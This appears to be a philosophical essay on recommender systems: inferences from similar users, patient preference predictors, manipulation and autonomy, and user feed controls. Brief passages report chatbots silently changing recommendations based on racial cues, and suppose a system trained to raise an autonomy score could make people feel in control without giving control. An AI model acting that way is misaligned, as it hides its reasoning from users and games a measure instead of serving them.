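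Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, defends the idea by arguing that belief differs from confidence in this respect. Forming a belief closes an inquiry, whereas being 80% confident leaves it open. A belief can also amount to blame. The partner might therefore wrong him by making up her mind too soon, even though she would do nothing wrong by growing more suspicious as the evidence came in. Quanbeck argues this for cases like the wine stain but doesn't try to prove it for beliefs based purely on statistics, which would include Spencer's.

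A recommender's score for Ana is a probability that changes with new data. If it fits the evidence, Quanbeck and his opponents should therefore agree that the score alone doesn't wrong her. The score probably isn't anyone's belief, since no employee may ever have thought about Ana. In practice, though, a platform can treat her taste as settled. If the system scores musicals low and so never shows her one, it will never collect the ratings that could prove it wrong. Fedorova and colleagues proposed showing people a few more niche items to serve minority tastes, and this would also let the system keep testing its predictions about Ana.

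Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, connect the way a belief can wrong someone with how we take account of what other people say. We can treat someone as a participant in a conversation, or treat her words as one more sign of how she will behave. Suppose Ana says she doesn't want gossip videos, but a company keeps showing them because similar users who said the same went on clicking. The company has replaced her answer with its prediction, and she has a complaint even if she clicks.

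The content of a guess also matters. According to Quanbeck, Schroeder thinks that a belief wrongs someone when it falsely diminishes them, for example by understating their contribution to the world. Believing that a diner will tip badly could do this, but believing that she will enjoy a comedy hardly could. Racial guesses about taste are harder to judge. Recommending a film with a mostly Black cast is not an insult, but a viewer who has spent her life being treated as a type may reasonably resent a company that appears to do the same. That history gives people a reason to object to sorting by race that doesn't apply to sorting by novelty sweaters.

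### When a guess becomes a decision

The same prediction, with the same accuracy, can be harmless or serious depending on how a service acts on it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people in a group want option A and 40 want B. If the service shows everyone both options, with A first, the 40 have to scroll for a moment. If it plays A automatically, they have to notice and switch it off. If it only ever gives everyone A, they never get what they wanted.

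Ana can still act on her differences from her group when a system only offers her something, because she can decline. She loses that power when the system decides for her, unless she can easily reverse the decision. High stakes make a mistake, and any delay in correcting it, more harmful. They can also strengthen the case for using group data, because refusing to predict may lead to a worse mistake. In one medical case, nearly everything counts against a group-based guess except the lack of a good alternative.

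### The patient preference predictor

Doctors sometimes have to choose a treatment for a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia and left no instructions. The usual standard, substituted judgement, is to choose what the patient would have chosen. Doctors normally ask a close relative, but *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), found that relatives correctly predicted patients' preferences only about 68% of the time.

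Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a statistical aid in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want if they lost the capacity to decide, and identify which personal characteristics were associated with which preferences. The predictor would then estimate which option a particular patient would most likely prefer, and her relatives and doctors would consider the estimate together. Rid and Wendler hoped that this would bring treatment closer to what patients want and reduce stress on families.

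Patient preference predictors resemble demographic filtering for a new user, except that a mistake may be fatal and the patient can't skip to the next suggestion. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, compares them with a long-standing problem in law. In Geddes's version of the problem, a ride-hailing car injures a pedestrian. In one case, a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80% of ride-hailing cars in the area are Ubers. The probabilities are the same, yet most people think only the witness could justify holding Uber liable.

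Sharadin concludes that if bare statistics are a serious problem in court, we should worry about them in hospitals too, and that if we can explain the worry away in one setting, we should be able to do so in the other. The comparison is useful, but some of the reasons for caution in court don't apply in a hospital. Geddes argues that people have less incentive to obey the law if courts punish them for what others do, and that other car companies would have less reason to drive safely if Uber always paid. A treatment decision weakens neither incentive. A court can also find that a claim hasn't been proved and leave matters as they were, but a hospital has no such neutral option, because withholding a ventilator is as much a decision as using one.

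In *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor*, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) defend the predictor against the objections that it fails to recognise a patient's freedom to choose and that it relies on evidence she would not have used herself. For example, a devout patient might refuse a ventilator because of her faith, while the predictor might use her age and postcode, which she would never give as reasons. They conclude that neither objection is a reason to reject the predictor. Wendler helped to devise the proposal, so this verdict isn't neutral, but it is hard to fault on the second objection. The predictor is meant to find out what the patient would have decided, and evidence can help with that without being among her reasons. A daughter who predicts her mother's choice by remembering her expression during a hospital visit also relies on such evidence.

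The objection about freedom has more force if the hospital treats the estimate as decisive. Suppose the predictor gives a 75% chance that a patient would refuse treatment, but her sister recalls her saying last month that she would want it. Eidelson's first condition requires the doctors to give that conversation real weight, because it is evidence of the patient's own choice. If nobody knew her, the 75% may be the best evidence available, and ignoring it would do nothing for her autonomy. While they are well, people could also say whether they would want doctors to use such a predictor, which would make its use partly their own decision.

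In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues try to remove the reliance on groups. They suggest adapting a language model to the individual patient with material such as her writing and records of her past medical decisions. Estimating her preferences from this material answers part of the complaint about demographic averages. Sharadin replied the same year that such predictors are neither technically feasible nor ethically desirable.

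A language model that uses a patient's emails to predict what she would want still relies on data about other people, because it learned to interpret her emails from the writing of a vast number of them. Kantharuban and colleagues found that chatbots changed their recommendations when a request mentioned things associated with a racial group, often without acknowledging it. A personalised predictor might respond to similar associations in a patient's emails, and her family would find this much harder to notice than a report stating that the estimate used her age. Her past writing is also only evidence of what she would want, since people write about death differently when they are healthy, and her messages to friends may never mention ventilators.

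### Which objections apply to films and news

Film recommendations are nearly the opposite of the medical case. Ana can reject a suggestion in a second and search for something else, so nobody needs proof before offering her a thriller, and the problem of bare statistics hardly applies. A list of films also doesn't deny her power to choose otherwise. The general argument for premise 2 therefore fails here, and so does the claim that every accurate guess from similar people wrongs the person it concerns.

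Narrower objections do apply to film recommendations. A service shows too little regard for Ana's individuality if it keeps relying on her age after she has given it better evidence, or if it gives a thousand accidental pauses more weight than the one thing she has told it. It treats people with rare tastes unfairly if its errors repeatedly fall on them and the company could serve them better at little cost. Sorting people by race needs a stronger justification than sorting them by what they have watched, because of what racial sorting has meant for the people concerned.

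News feeds are harder to defend as merely offering suggestions. Someone can knowingly reject a bad film suggestion, but a reader can't object to an article that the feed left out without her knowledge. The effects of a news feed may also be harder to reverse. In the trial on X, people who switched on the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. A news feed can affect other people too, since the reader may vote based on what she has read.

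If a feed infers Ana's politics from people like her and then shows her only their side, it is hard for her to prove the guess wrong. Quanbeck's worry about closing an inquiry too soon fits this case better than films. Ana has much less to complain about if the feed makes the same guess but regularly includes other views and responds when she reads them.

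## Arguments over shaping what a person wants

A news feed might guess Ana's politics wrongly from people like her, then show her one-sided articles for a year until her views change and the guess becomes right. Because the guess now fits her own behaviour, she has little reason to complain that the company has mistaken her for someone else. If the company has wronged her, it did so by changing what she wants.

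People who make this complaint usually appeal to autonomy, which means governing one's life by aims one can understand and endorse on reflection. A feed might interfere with Ana's autonomy by catering to desires she would rather not have, or by giving her new ones.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. When the craving wins, Frankfurt calls the addict a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". The wish is a second-order desire, and Frankfurt thinks it reflects who the addict is more than the craving does.

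Brown builds an account of authenticity on this idea. In his account, being authentic involves acting on desires one endorses on reflection and understanding oneself well enough to know which desires those are. In one of his examples, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents but would much rather be a painter. She goes to the office every day, so anyone who judged her only by her behaviour would conclude that she wanted to practise law.

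A recommender trained on engagement judges people in much the same way. In Brown's example of the twelve-second view, it should show more such videos if the viewer enjoyed it, fewer if she hated it or thinks it was a waste of time, and the same number if her husband was talking. Brown concludes that a system relying on such signals can't track second-order desires.

More data would solve part of this problem. Husbands interrupt all kinds of videos, so the interruptions mostly cancel out over hundreds of views. But Ana might regret every gossip video she watches, in which case her views would stay ambiguous however many the system recorded.

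A company could still estimate a user's second-order desires by surveying similar people. Suppose it surveys 200 users who watch gossip videos about as often as Ana does, and 140 say they wish they watched fewer. It could infer a 70% chance that Ana would say the same. Brown's argument therefore counts against relying on engagement alone, but not against every inference from behaviour. However, the company would be using strangers' answers to decide what Ana thinks of her own desires, when it could ask her.

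There is good evidence that people's behaviour often conflicts with their second-order desires. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, though nobody paid them to. Over 12 weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is more convincing than regret expressed in a survey, because people acted on their wish to use their phones less. But the experiment concerned how long people used their phones, so it doesn't show that recommendations based on similar users caused the conflict.

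### Manipulation

Changing Ana's desires is different from ignoring her second-order desires. One argument against changing them, which Brown takes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is that platforms manipulate people. They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits someone's vulnerabilities to steer her towards the manipulator's ends. They discuss a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Detecting these feelings could have let advertisers reach them at those moments. Facebook denied targeting people in this way.

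A friend who tells Ana why she should watch a series gives her reasons she can weigh. If she doesn't know someone is influencing her, she can't allow for it and may not really know why she chose as she did. Peer-group data could make this worse. If people like Ana watch longest when they are lonely, a system can learn what keeps them watching and show it to her late at night, even if she has never noticed this weakness.

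But the account requires somebody to intend the influence to be hidden. With reinforcement learning, influence can arise that nobody at the company planned, and then it's unclear who the manipulator is. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) offers a definition that fits this case better, on which manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. The manipulator doesn't care whether the influence helps people to see good reasons for what they do. A company that rewards its system for engagement and never asks why people stay could therefore manipulate them without a plan. This definition may be too broad, since it also seems to cover a radio station that plays whatever keeps people listening.

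Attempts at manipulation can be wrong even when they fail. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish between being autonomous and having a right to be treated as someone who is. If a site fills its front page with clickbait and an experienced user ignores it, she remains as autonomous as before, but the site has still treated her as someone to exploit.

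### The fox and the grapes

People can lose a desire without anyone deceiving them. In an old fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that adjust, without the person noticing, to what she can get. He contrasted them with the wants of someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with less.

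If a film service hardly ever shows Ana musicals, she may come to believe she never liked them much. A satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal the loss, because she would truthfully say she was happy with her recommendations. Similarly, in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the system that best satisfied people's current tastes gave them choices worth nothing by their original tastes.

The comparison between Ana and the fox is weak for a film she already knows about, because she can search for a musical in seconds, whereas the fox can't get the grapes whatever it does. But the fox can see the grapes, while Ana's feed chooses from millions of posts, and she can't search for a subject she has never heard of or notice that it is missing.

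One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option returns. If Ana goes back to musicals soon after they reappear on her screen, she had probably just adjusted to their absence. If she doesn't, she may have lost interest for reasons of her own, or the adjustment may have become permanent.

### Tastes that come from other people

All tastes come partly from other people. Ana may love slasher films because her older brother used to rent them. She never agreed to let him shape her taste, and without him she might have preferred westerns, but we still consider her love of slasher films her own. If a company wronged people whenever it influenced what they want, then brothers, teachers and film critics would too.

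Bonicalzi and colleagues defend a version of this reply. They cite psychological research suggesting that even trivial features of a situation affect people's choices, and they argue that no realistic idea of autonomy can require freedom from all outside influence. Recommendations can even support autonomy by helping someone with limited time find what suits her. Without the recommender, a popularity chart or a shop window would shape Ana's tastes instead.

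This refutes the simple argument that a feed wrongs Ana because it changed her, but it doesn't show that all influence is acceptable. Bonicalzi and colleagues say the problem is recommendations that override a user's needs through manipulation or deception. They note that most recommenders serve somebody else's interests as well as the user's. Ana's brother, by contrast, earned nothing from her taste, and she could see what he was like and argue with him.

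A commercial motive is not enough to condemn an influence, because a bookseller also profits from Ana's taste. But the bookseller does well mainly if she likes the book and comes back. A company that sells advertising in its app earns money from Ana's time whether or not she is glad she spent it there, so the company has less reason to care which of her desires the app strengthens.

### Tests for acceptable influence

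Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and a single example helps to compare them. Suppose that in January, Ana has a mild interest in gossip videos and wishes she didn't. Her feed shows her more and more of them because people with similar viewing records kept watching. By December she loves them, thinks of herself as a gossip fan and is happy to be one.

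Frankfurt's work suggests asking whether she endorses her desire on reflection. In December she does, so by this test nothing is wrong. But the feed may have produced her endorsement along with the desire. The experiments by Summers and colleagues make this plausible, since people who believed an advert reflected their own behaviour changed how they saw themselves. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that theories of this kind usually have to accept that nothing is wrong in such cases, because they consider how a person's desires fit together and not where they came from.

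Asking Ana in January instead would give the answer that critics want, but it would also let her veto changes she couldn't foresee, including ones she would later be grateful for. People can also reflect on what they want and still be wrong, whenever they are asked. A man whose parents taught him to be ashamed of romance novels may sincerely wish he didn't enjoy them, but the shame is probably a bigger threat to his autonomy than the novels are.

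Other theories of autonomy ask whether a person can respond to reasons. We could tell Ana that half an hour of gossip a day adds up to more than 180 hours a year, or that many of the stories were false, and see whether this makes any difference to her. Her response would be informative, but some people who love gossip would shrug at both facts even if no one had manipulated them. Theories that look at the history of a desire must also distinguish histories that undermine autonomy from ordinary causes, which Bonicalzi and colleagues note is hard to do without being arbitrary.

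Transparency about a recommender's influence may not be enough to prevent manipulation. The app could tell Ana in January, "We show you gossip because people like you watch it for longest." She might understand this, and her tastes could still change in the same way by December. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) holds that people can be manipulated even if they know about the influence and how it works. The MovieLens users studied by Cosley and colleagues could tell when someone had tampered with the predicted ratings, but their own ratings still moved towards the predictions.

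The transparency test can also reject harmless systems. Nobody can explain in words what each of the 256 numbers in a Deezer vector means, but a playlist built from them needn't threaten anyone's autonomy. A defender of the test could reply that Ana only needs to know roughly what the company is trying to do and how. That is reasonable, but a company could then pass the test with two sentences on a settings page.

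Ashton and Franklin propose asking about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences and how they should change. Someone can like a film and be glad she does, or like it and wish she didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so many dishes contain them. People also care what causes their preferences to change. Most of us welcome new tastes that come from learning and experience, but object if someone else engineers them without our permission.

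By this test, a recommender may gradually introduce the mushroom-hater to mushrooms, but it shouldn't cultivate Ana's interest in gossip, because in January she wished she didn't have it. Technical penalties on preference shift include no such test, and Ashton and Franklin object that these penalties ignore whether people welcome the change. They add that someone may not want to lose a guilty pleasure, so a company shouldn't assume that Ana wants to lose her interest in gossip just because it embarrasses her.

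They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something it expects to change the user, a bit like the film ratings that warn viewers about violence. But no single video turns Ana into a gossip fan, so asking about each one would be pointless. Asking in January about the whole year would require the company to predict how a year of videos would change her.

Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could change the meta-preference first. In February, Ana's feed might show her videos arguing that gossip is harmless fun and that only snobs look down on it. If she dropped her objection, the company could ask for her consent in March and get it. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Their example is a nearby fast-food restaurant, which may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But a recommender,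 unlike a restaurant, can show someone arguments against a meta-preference for hours a day, and they leave open how easily a recommender could change one.

The remaining proposal is to measure autonomy directly. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, points out that engineers have mathematical definitions of fairness and privacy but none of autonomy. Psychologists, however, measure it with questionnaires. One, the Index of Autonomous Functioning, covers whether people act in line with their values, whether they take an interest in their own experience, and how susceptible they are to control by others. The index was designed to measure a trait of individuals, but researchers have also averaged scores across older adults to assess how new technology affects them. Varshney proposes doing the same for recommenders and using the results to design better ones.

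This would at least make companies' claims about autonomy testable, although Varshney's position paper doesn't report a trial. Ana could well score high in December because she feels that her tastes are her own. If someone then showed her how the feed had changed them, her score might fall, even though she would understand her situation better. Averages can also hide harm. If 95 users gain 0.1 points each and 5 lose a whole point, the average rises by 0.045 points. And a system trained to raise the score might learn to make people feel in control without giving them any more control.

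Several of these tests can give the wrong result because they rely only on what Ana thinks while she is still using the feed. Her opinion would be better evidence if she gave it after a month or two away, knowing what the feed had shown her and why. If she still wanted gossip videos and was still glad to want them, it would be hard to argue that the company had wronged her by changing her taste. It might have wronged her earlier, if it ignored her when she said in January that she wanted fewer of these videos.

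### Learning about oneself from a feed

Shaping what people want can also help them find out what they want. Recommendations prompted the BBC journalist Ellie House to think about her sexuality. In *How did Netflix know I was gay before I did?* (House, 2023), she writes that she had had one long-term boyfriend before she realised, in her second year of university, that she was bisexual. Technology companies seemed to have worked it out several months earlier. According to PinkNews' *Netflix, Spotify and TikTok ‘knew journalist was bisexual before she did’* (2023), her TikTok feed was also full of videos by bisexual creators, though she said she had never searched for LGBTQ+ content.

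Doyle (2024), in *Listening to algorithms*, argues that something is wrong with handing such questions to a machine. Brown describes the main example, an Amazon wristband called Halo that estimated its wearer's mood from her tone of voice. It would be odd to tell a friend, "I'm angry, because my wristband says so." Doyle attributes this oddness to the special authority we have over our own minds, which we have because it is up to us what we believe, want and intend. Doyle writes that someone who simply accepts an algorithm's answer surrenders "the job of making up our own minds". Each of us feels entitled to be an exception to what is true of people like us, as with the claim to be treated as an individual in court.

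Brown replies that a feed can prompt people to ask a question about themselves and leave them to answer it. Netflix's recommendations led House to ask whether she might be bisexual, and she worked out the answer herself. Brown adds that it can be rational to learn about oneself from similar people. Someone deciding whether to have a child might sensibly ask how parenthood turned out for people with similar lives and personalities, although philosophers disagree about whether she can learn from their experience what it would be like for her.

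The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to, because Doyle objects only to accepting an algorithm's prediction without weighing it against anything else. The objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. If Ana wonders whether she intends to see a musical tonight, she answers the question by deciding, and a prediction can't decide for her. House couldn't answer the question of whether she was attracted to women by deciding, so outside evidence was more useful to her. It was still up to her what to call herself, whom to tell and whether to act on the attraction.

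An invented example shows how strong such evidence is. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 young women on a service are bisexual, and that the service recommends series with lesbian storylines to 200 of the 1,000, including 40 of those 50. A woman who gets the recommendations has a 20% chance of being bisexual, compared with 5% for the whole group. She has a reason to ask herself whether she is bisexual, but four out of five women who get the recommendations would be wrong to conclude that they are. Women for whom the recommendations were wrong are also unlikely to write an article about it, so published stories like House's make recommenders look more accurate than they are.

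In practice, it can be hard to separate raising a question from suggesting an answer. If a friend asks House once whether she might like women, House is left to think about it. A feed that shows her content on the subject every evening for months gives the idea more weight, even if she never consciously defers to the feed.

Brown's own cases show how a user can misread a feed. Hao, a man in his forties, has been with his wife since his early twenties. He knows he is bisexual, but it plays little part in his life until he notices how much LGBTQ+ content his feed contains. He concludes that he behaves like other members of that community, and wants to explore this side of himself. Farah comes from a conservative Muslim family and thinks of herself as progressive. She is annoyed when her feed shows content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides she must be behaving like one, so she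 spends more time with progressive friends and limits contact with her conservative relatives.

Both might be wrong about why they were shown these posts. Hao may live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents, and Farah in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslims, and their feeds may be based on their addresses. The mistake matters little for Hao, since he is bisexual whatever his feed is based on. But Farah may be distancing herself from her family to overcome a tendency she doesn't have. Brown argues that a note saying "users like you" enjoyed these posts would help neither of them unless it also said how those users were like them.

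Doyle argues in *There's Something About Authority* that when someone says what she is consciously thinking or feeling, we should presume she is right, and anyone who disagrees must be able to explain how she went wrong. Suppose Ana says she is bored with gossip videos, but the company's data show her still opening them. The data alone don't explain how she could be mistaken about her boredom, since she may be opening them out of habit. But the presumption covers only current, conscious states. If Ana says she will never want to watch gossip again, the company's prediction may well be better than hers.

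Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, examines the popular claim that algorithms will soon know people better than they know themselves. Razinsky accepts that algorithms can outperform people's knowledge of themselves, which is partial and biased, but argues that understanding oneself is a continuing effort to make sense of what matters to oneself. A system that sorts people into clusters to predict their behaviour is doing something different. House's story fits this description. Netflix may have had a vector that placed her near certain other viewers, but nothing in a vector has to mean "bisexual", and she supplied that meaning herself.

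### Experiences that people can't compare

House could make sense of her recommendations partly because she already knew the word "bisexual", but people don't always have the concept they need. The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, an American woman who was sexually harassed before there was a term for it. Wood could neither fully understand what had happened to her nor explain it to others. Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases like this, where people can't make sense of an important part of their experience because society lacks the concepts for it. The term "sexual harassment" emerged after women at Cornell University met in a seminar and found that they had similar stories.

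Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling makes such discoveries harder. Unlike people in a seminar room, who can see what the others see, someone looking at a personalised feed doesn't know what it shows anybody else. Milano and Prunkl call this condition epistemic fragmentation. They cite an experiment in which Google showed fewer adverts for highly paid jobs to users whose settings listed them as female. A woman who saw only badly paid jobs couldn't tell whether everyone was seeing the same ones, and researchers found the pattern only by comparing many profiles.

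Milano and Prunkl describe three ways in which this can deprive people of concepts. People with the same experience may never find one another, and so never develop a concept for it. This is especially likely when a system groups people by features that have no name. Users may have a useful concept that never reaches the people in charge, as when a platform moderates posts using fixed categories that its users didn't help write. Or someone may not realise that a widely known concept applies to her. A rejected job applicant may know what sex discrimination is and still believe that her CV was the problem.

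Some of their examples support the argument better than others. The women who saw the job adverts had the concept of discrimination and lacked only the evidence, which access to data could supply. Milano and Prunkl also discuss girls who know that Instagram pictures are posed and filtered but feel inadequate when they see them. Isolation hardly explains that feeling, because many of the girls see similar pictures and discuss them at school. Milano and Prunkl attribute it to repeated exposure and to sexist ideas about how women should look.

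Online platforms also help people acquire concepts. Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that the internet has made it easier than ever for members of marginalised groups to find one another, and that privacy can give people room to explore new ideas. House's feeds showed her stories about women attracted to women before she had told anyone she might be one of them. The Black subscribers who complained about Netflix in 2018 also recognised a shared pattern.

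Whether ordinary users can suffer hermeneutical injustice depends on how it is defined. On Fricker's view, the lack of concepts must result from the marginalisation of a group the person belongs to. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, objects that this requirement can't account for one of Fricker's main examples, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. If the requirement is too strict, a user could suffer this injustice because of a machine-made cluster that matches no disadvantaged group.

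Fragmentation also makes it harder for people to notice changes in their own tastes. Suppose Ana and her sister liked similar videos in January, but by December one feed is full of gossip and the other of cookery. Comparing screens would give Ana a reason to suspect that her feed had contributed to her new enthusiasm, but if she sees only her own, she will probably assume that she has discovered what she likes.

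## Tests of designs that let users correct the system

Suppose Ana does compare screens with her sister and decides she no longer wants gossip videos. She could stop opening them and wait for the system to adjust, but until then she would have to resist every one it showed her. Several platforms now let her tell the company directly that she doesn't want them. How much this helps depends on whether she finds the setting and what the company does with her answer.

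### Buttons, surveys and written requests

Facebook has been adding ways to ask users what they want for years. Nieman Lab's *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want* reports a 2021 announcement that the company would use more direct feedback when ordering posts. In October 2022, Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". Pressing them had only a temporary effect, and Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* quotes the company's explanation that "Show less" would "temporarily decrease" a post's ranking score.

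Meta (2022) explained in an engineering post on the same day that likes and other interactions give it billions of examples to learn from, but the buttons give it far fewer. So it trained a model to predict people's preferences from this feedback and connected the model to its existing recommender. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, a paper about a tool for building one's own feed, note that platforms extend survey answers to other users in much the same way. Asking people what they want therefore doesn't stop platforms from relying on similar people. If Ana never presses a button, the company may still estimate her answer from the answers of people who did.

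In 2026, Meta's apps began accepting requests in ordinary language. Threads launched "Dear Algo" in February and "Your Algo" on 16 June, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. On 13 October, as Hutchinson reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026), Facebook added a chatbot prompt that lets people add or remove interests. The prompt is part of a tool called "Your Algorithm", which also shows people the interests Facebook has inferred from their behaviour in the app and lets them edit the list. Instagram has topic controls under the same name.

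Most of these controls are weaker than they look. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Facebook combines people's instructions with its existing signals, although it says recommendations can change within the same session. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, adds that a new interest gets extra weight only for a limited period.

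| Control | What the user does | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, "Show more" and "Show less" (2022) | Presses a button on a post | The change in ranking score is temporary |
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" (2026) | Edits a list of inferred interests or writes a request | Facebook weighs the request against other signals, and the boost for a new interest runs out |
| TikTok, topic controls | Adjusts how often a topic appears | The topic does not disappear completely |
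| Instagram, reset | Starts again with fresh recommendations | Later behaviour builds a new profile |

A different drawback of "Dear Algo" is that users make their requests in public posts. Someone who wants fewer videos about an illness would have to mention the illness where people she knows could see it.

Written requests also need interpreting, and Facebook uses large language models to do it. These models may respond to hints about the user's identity, as the chatbots tested by Kantharuban and colleagues did. Suppose a user asks for "fewer disaster videos, they upset everyone at my mum's mosque". The model should reduce disaster videos, but it might also use the mention of a mosque to guess what else she would like. This is only a risk, since those tests didn't include Facebook's tool. Still, a user can't assume that making a request in her own words will prevent guesses based on other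 people.

### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, describes someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness. Suppose the reader tells the app to stop recommending the subject, then opens one article about it a week later. The app now has a click that conflicts with the reader's instruction.

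If a platform treats a user's instruction as one more signal, the instruction can wear off even though the user hasn't changed their mind. Suppose gossip videos score 1.2 for Ana and competing videos score 1.0. Her request for less gossip subtracts 0.5, so gossip falls to 0.7 and she rarely sees it. If the effect of the request halves every two weeks, gossip will score 0.95 after two weeks and 1.075 after four, which is above the competing videos again. In the meantime Ana has seen hardly any gossip videos to ignore, so the system has collected little data that would lower its original estimate of 1.2.

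Trattner thinks the answer should depend on what the user asked for. Seeing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and the user should know which one she is making. A platform can reasonably keep adjusting a "show less" preference in response to behaviour, but a pause should last as long as the platform said it would, even if the user reads a related article. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* likewise argues that platforms should have to respect the preferences they collect.

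Letting behaviour override a user's settings can be reasonable, because people change their minds and forget what they chose. Someone who excluded football after a bad season might be puzzled, two years later, that she never hears about her team. Her searches for match results are then a better guide to what she wants than her old instruction.

But a request to see less gossip is often a request for help against one's own later clicks. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the binding limits that people set on their phone use would have been useless if they had vanished the first time someone broke them. Wrongly dropping an exclusion also seems worse than wrongly keeping one. If the platform keeps an exclusion that Ana no longer wants, she can still search for gossip, or remove the exclusion if she can find it. If the platform drops one she still wants, she sees as much gossip as before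 and may not realise why. This seems to me a good reason for explicit exclusions to override later clicks by default, perhaps with an occasional reminder that they are still in force.

Trattner adds that users should know what will replace a topic they remove. If Ana removes gossip, the platform's next-best guess may be something very similar, such as royal weddings, because people who like one tend to like the other.

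### Whether the controls do what they promise

Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* describes doctoral student Cameron Moy's inventory of the feed controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with teenagers. Moy identified nine common types of control, which vary widely between platforms, and found them quite limited. He also concluded that there is "little understanding" of how platforms label content and how the controls change feeds. The inventory doesn't measure how many teenagers use the controls, which would be worth knowing because about one in five American teenagers say they use some platforms almost constantly.

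Users' own reports are discouraging. The Mozilla Foundation titled the qualitative part of its study of YouTube's controls "Nothing changed". El Malki and colleagues interviewed one person who said that asking Twitter for less of something had made no difference, and another who said the same of Bluesky, a smaller social network. A third still saw politics on Bluesky after muting 30 keywords to avoid it, but said that Twitter's "not interested" button worked well. Such reports are weak evidence for or against the controls, because people notice the unwanted posts that get through but can't see the ones that were kept out.

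Trattner proposes testing controls over time, by checking whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because a topic may become less common anyway. Suppose 20 of every 100 videos in Ana's feed are gossip in the week of a celebrity wedding. She presses "show less", and the following week only 12 are. If similar users who didn't press anything went from 20 to 14 because the wedding was over, the button removed 2 videos per 100, not 8. A company could easily run this comparison by making the button do nothing for a few randomly chosen users for a week, though it would be deceiving them. Outside researchers could do something similar with pairs of fake accounts.

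### Starting again

A reset discards all of a user's earlier instructions, so the system doesn't have to select which ones to use. After a reset, Instagram starts personalising recommendations again from later interactions, and users can choose to review the accounts they follow.

A reset suits someone who wants a fresh start, but it is a clumsy way to fix one mistake. To get rid of gossip, Ana would have to give up everything useful that Instagram had learned about her. And if her feed has already given her a taste for gossip, a reset changes only the company's record of her, so her clicks could rebuild the same profile within a few days.

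The trial on X suggested that an algorithm can influence whom people follow, so a reset that keeps Ana's follows also keeps that influence. Deleting them, however, would cut her off from her friends. An optional review of the accounts she follows is a sensible compromise, though it would be slightly tedious for someone who follows 800.

A reset could also make the company rely more on group data, at least for a while, because without her history Ana is in much the same position as Deezer's newcomers. Someone who resets her feed because she is tired of being treated as a type may therefore get recommendations based on even cruder categories.

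### Explanations and profiles that users can edit

People need to know what the system has assumed to correct a particular mistake. Fortune (2015) describes how Pandora, a music service, explained its choices. If someone listening to a Led Zeppelin station asked why it was playing the Beatles' "Come Together", Pandora would explain that the song had similar blues influences, repetitive melodic phrasing and a minor key. The article suggests that listeners are more forgiving of a bad recommendation when they know the reason for it.

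A forgiving listener is useful to Pandora but can't necessarily correct the system. Pandora's reasons at least name features of the music that a listener could reject, whereas a note reading "users like you enjoyed this", the kind Brown criticised, gives Ana nothing comparable. El Malki and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations help most when people have a way to act on them, and can otherwise overwhelm people or give them a false sense of control.

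Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, try to provide the explanation and the means of acting on it together. Their method has four steps:

1. A model that can process images, sound or video describes each item in words, without seeing its title or artist.
2. A language model condenses the descriptions of everything a user has chosen into a short written profile.
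3. A neural network turns the profile into a vector. Training moves this vector close to the one that an ordinary collaborative filtering model gives the same user.
4. A copy of the scoring part of the collaborative filtering model, adjusted to work with these vectors, uses the new vector to score the items.

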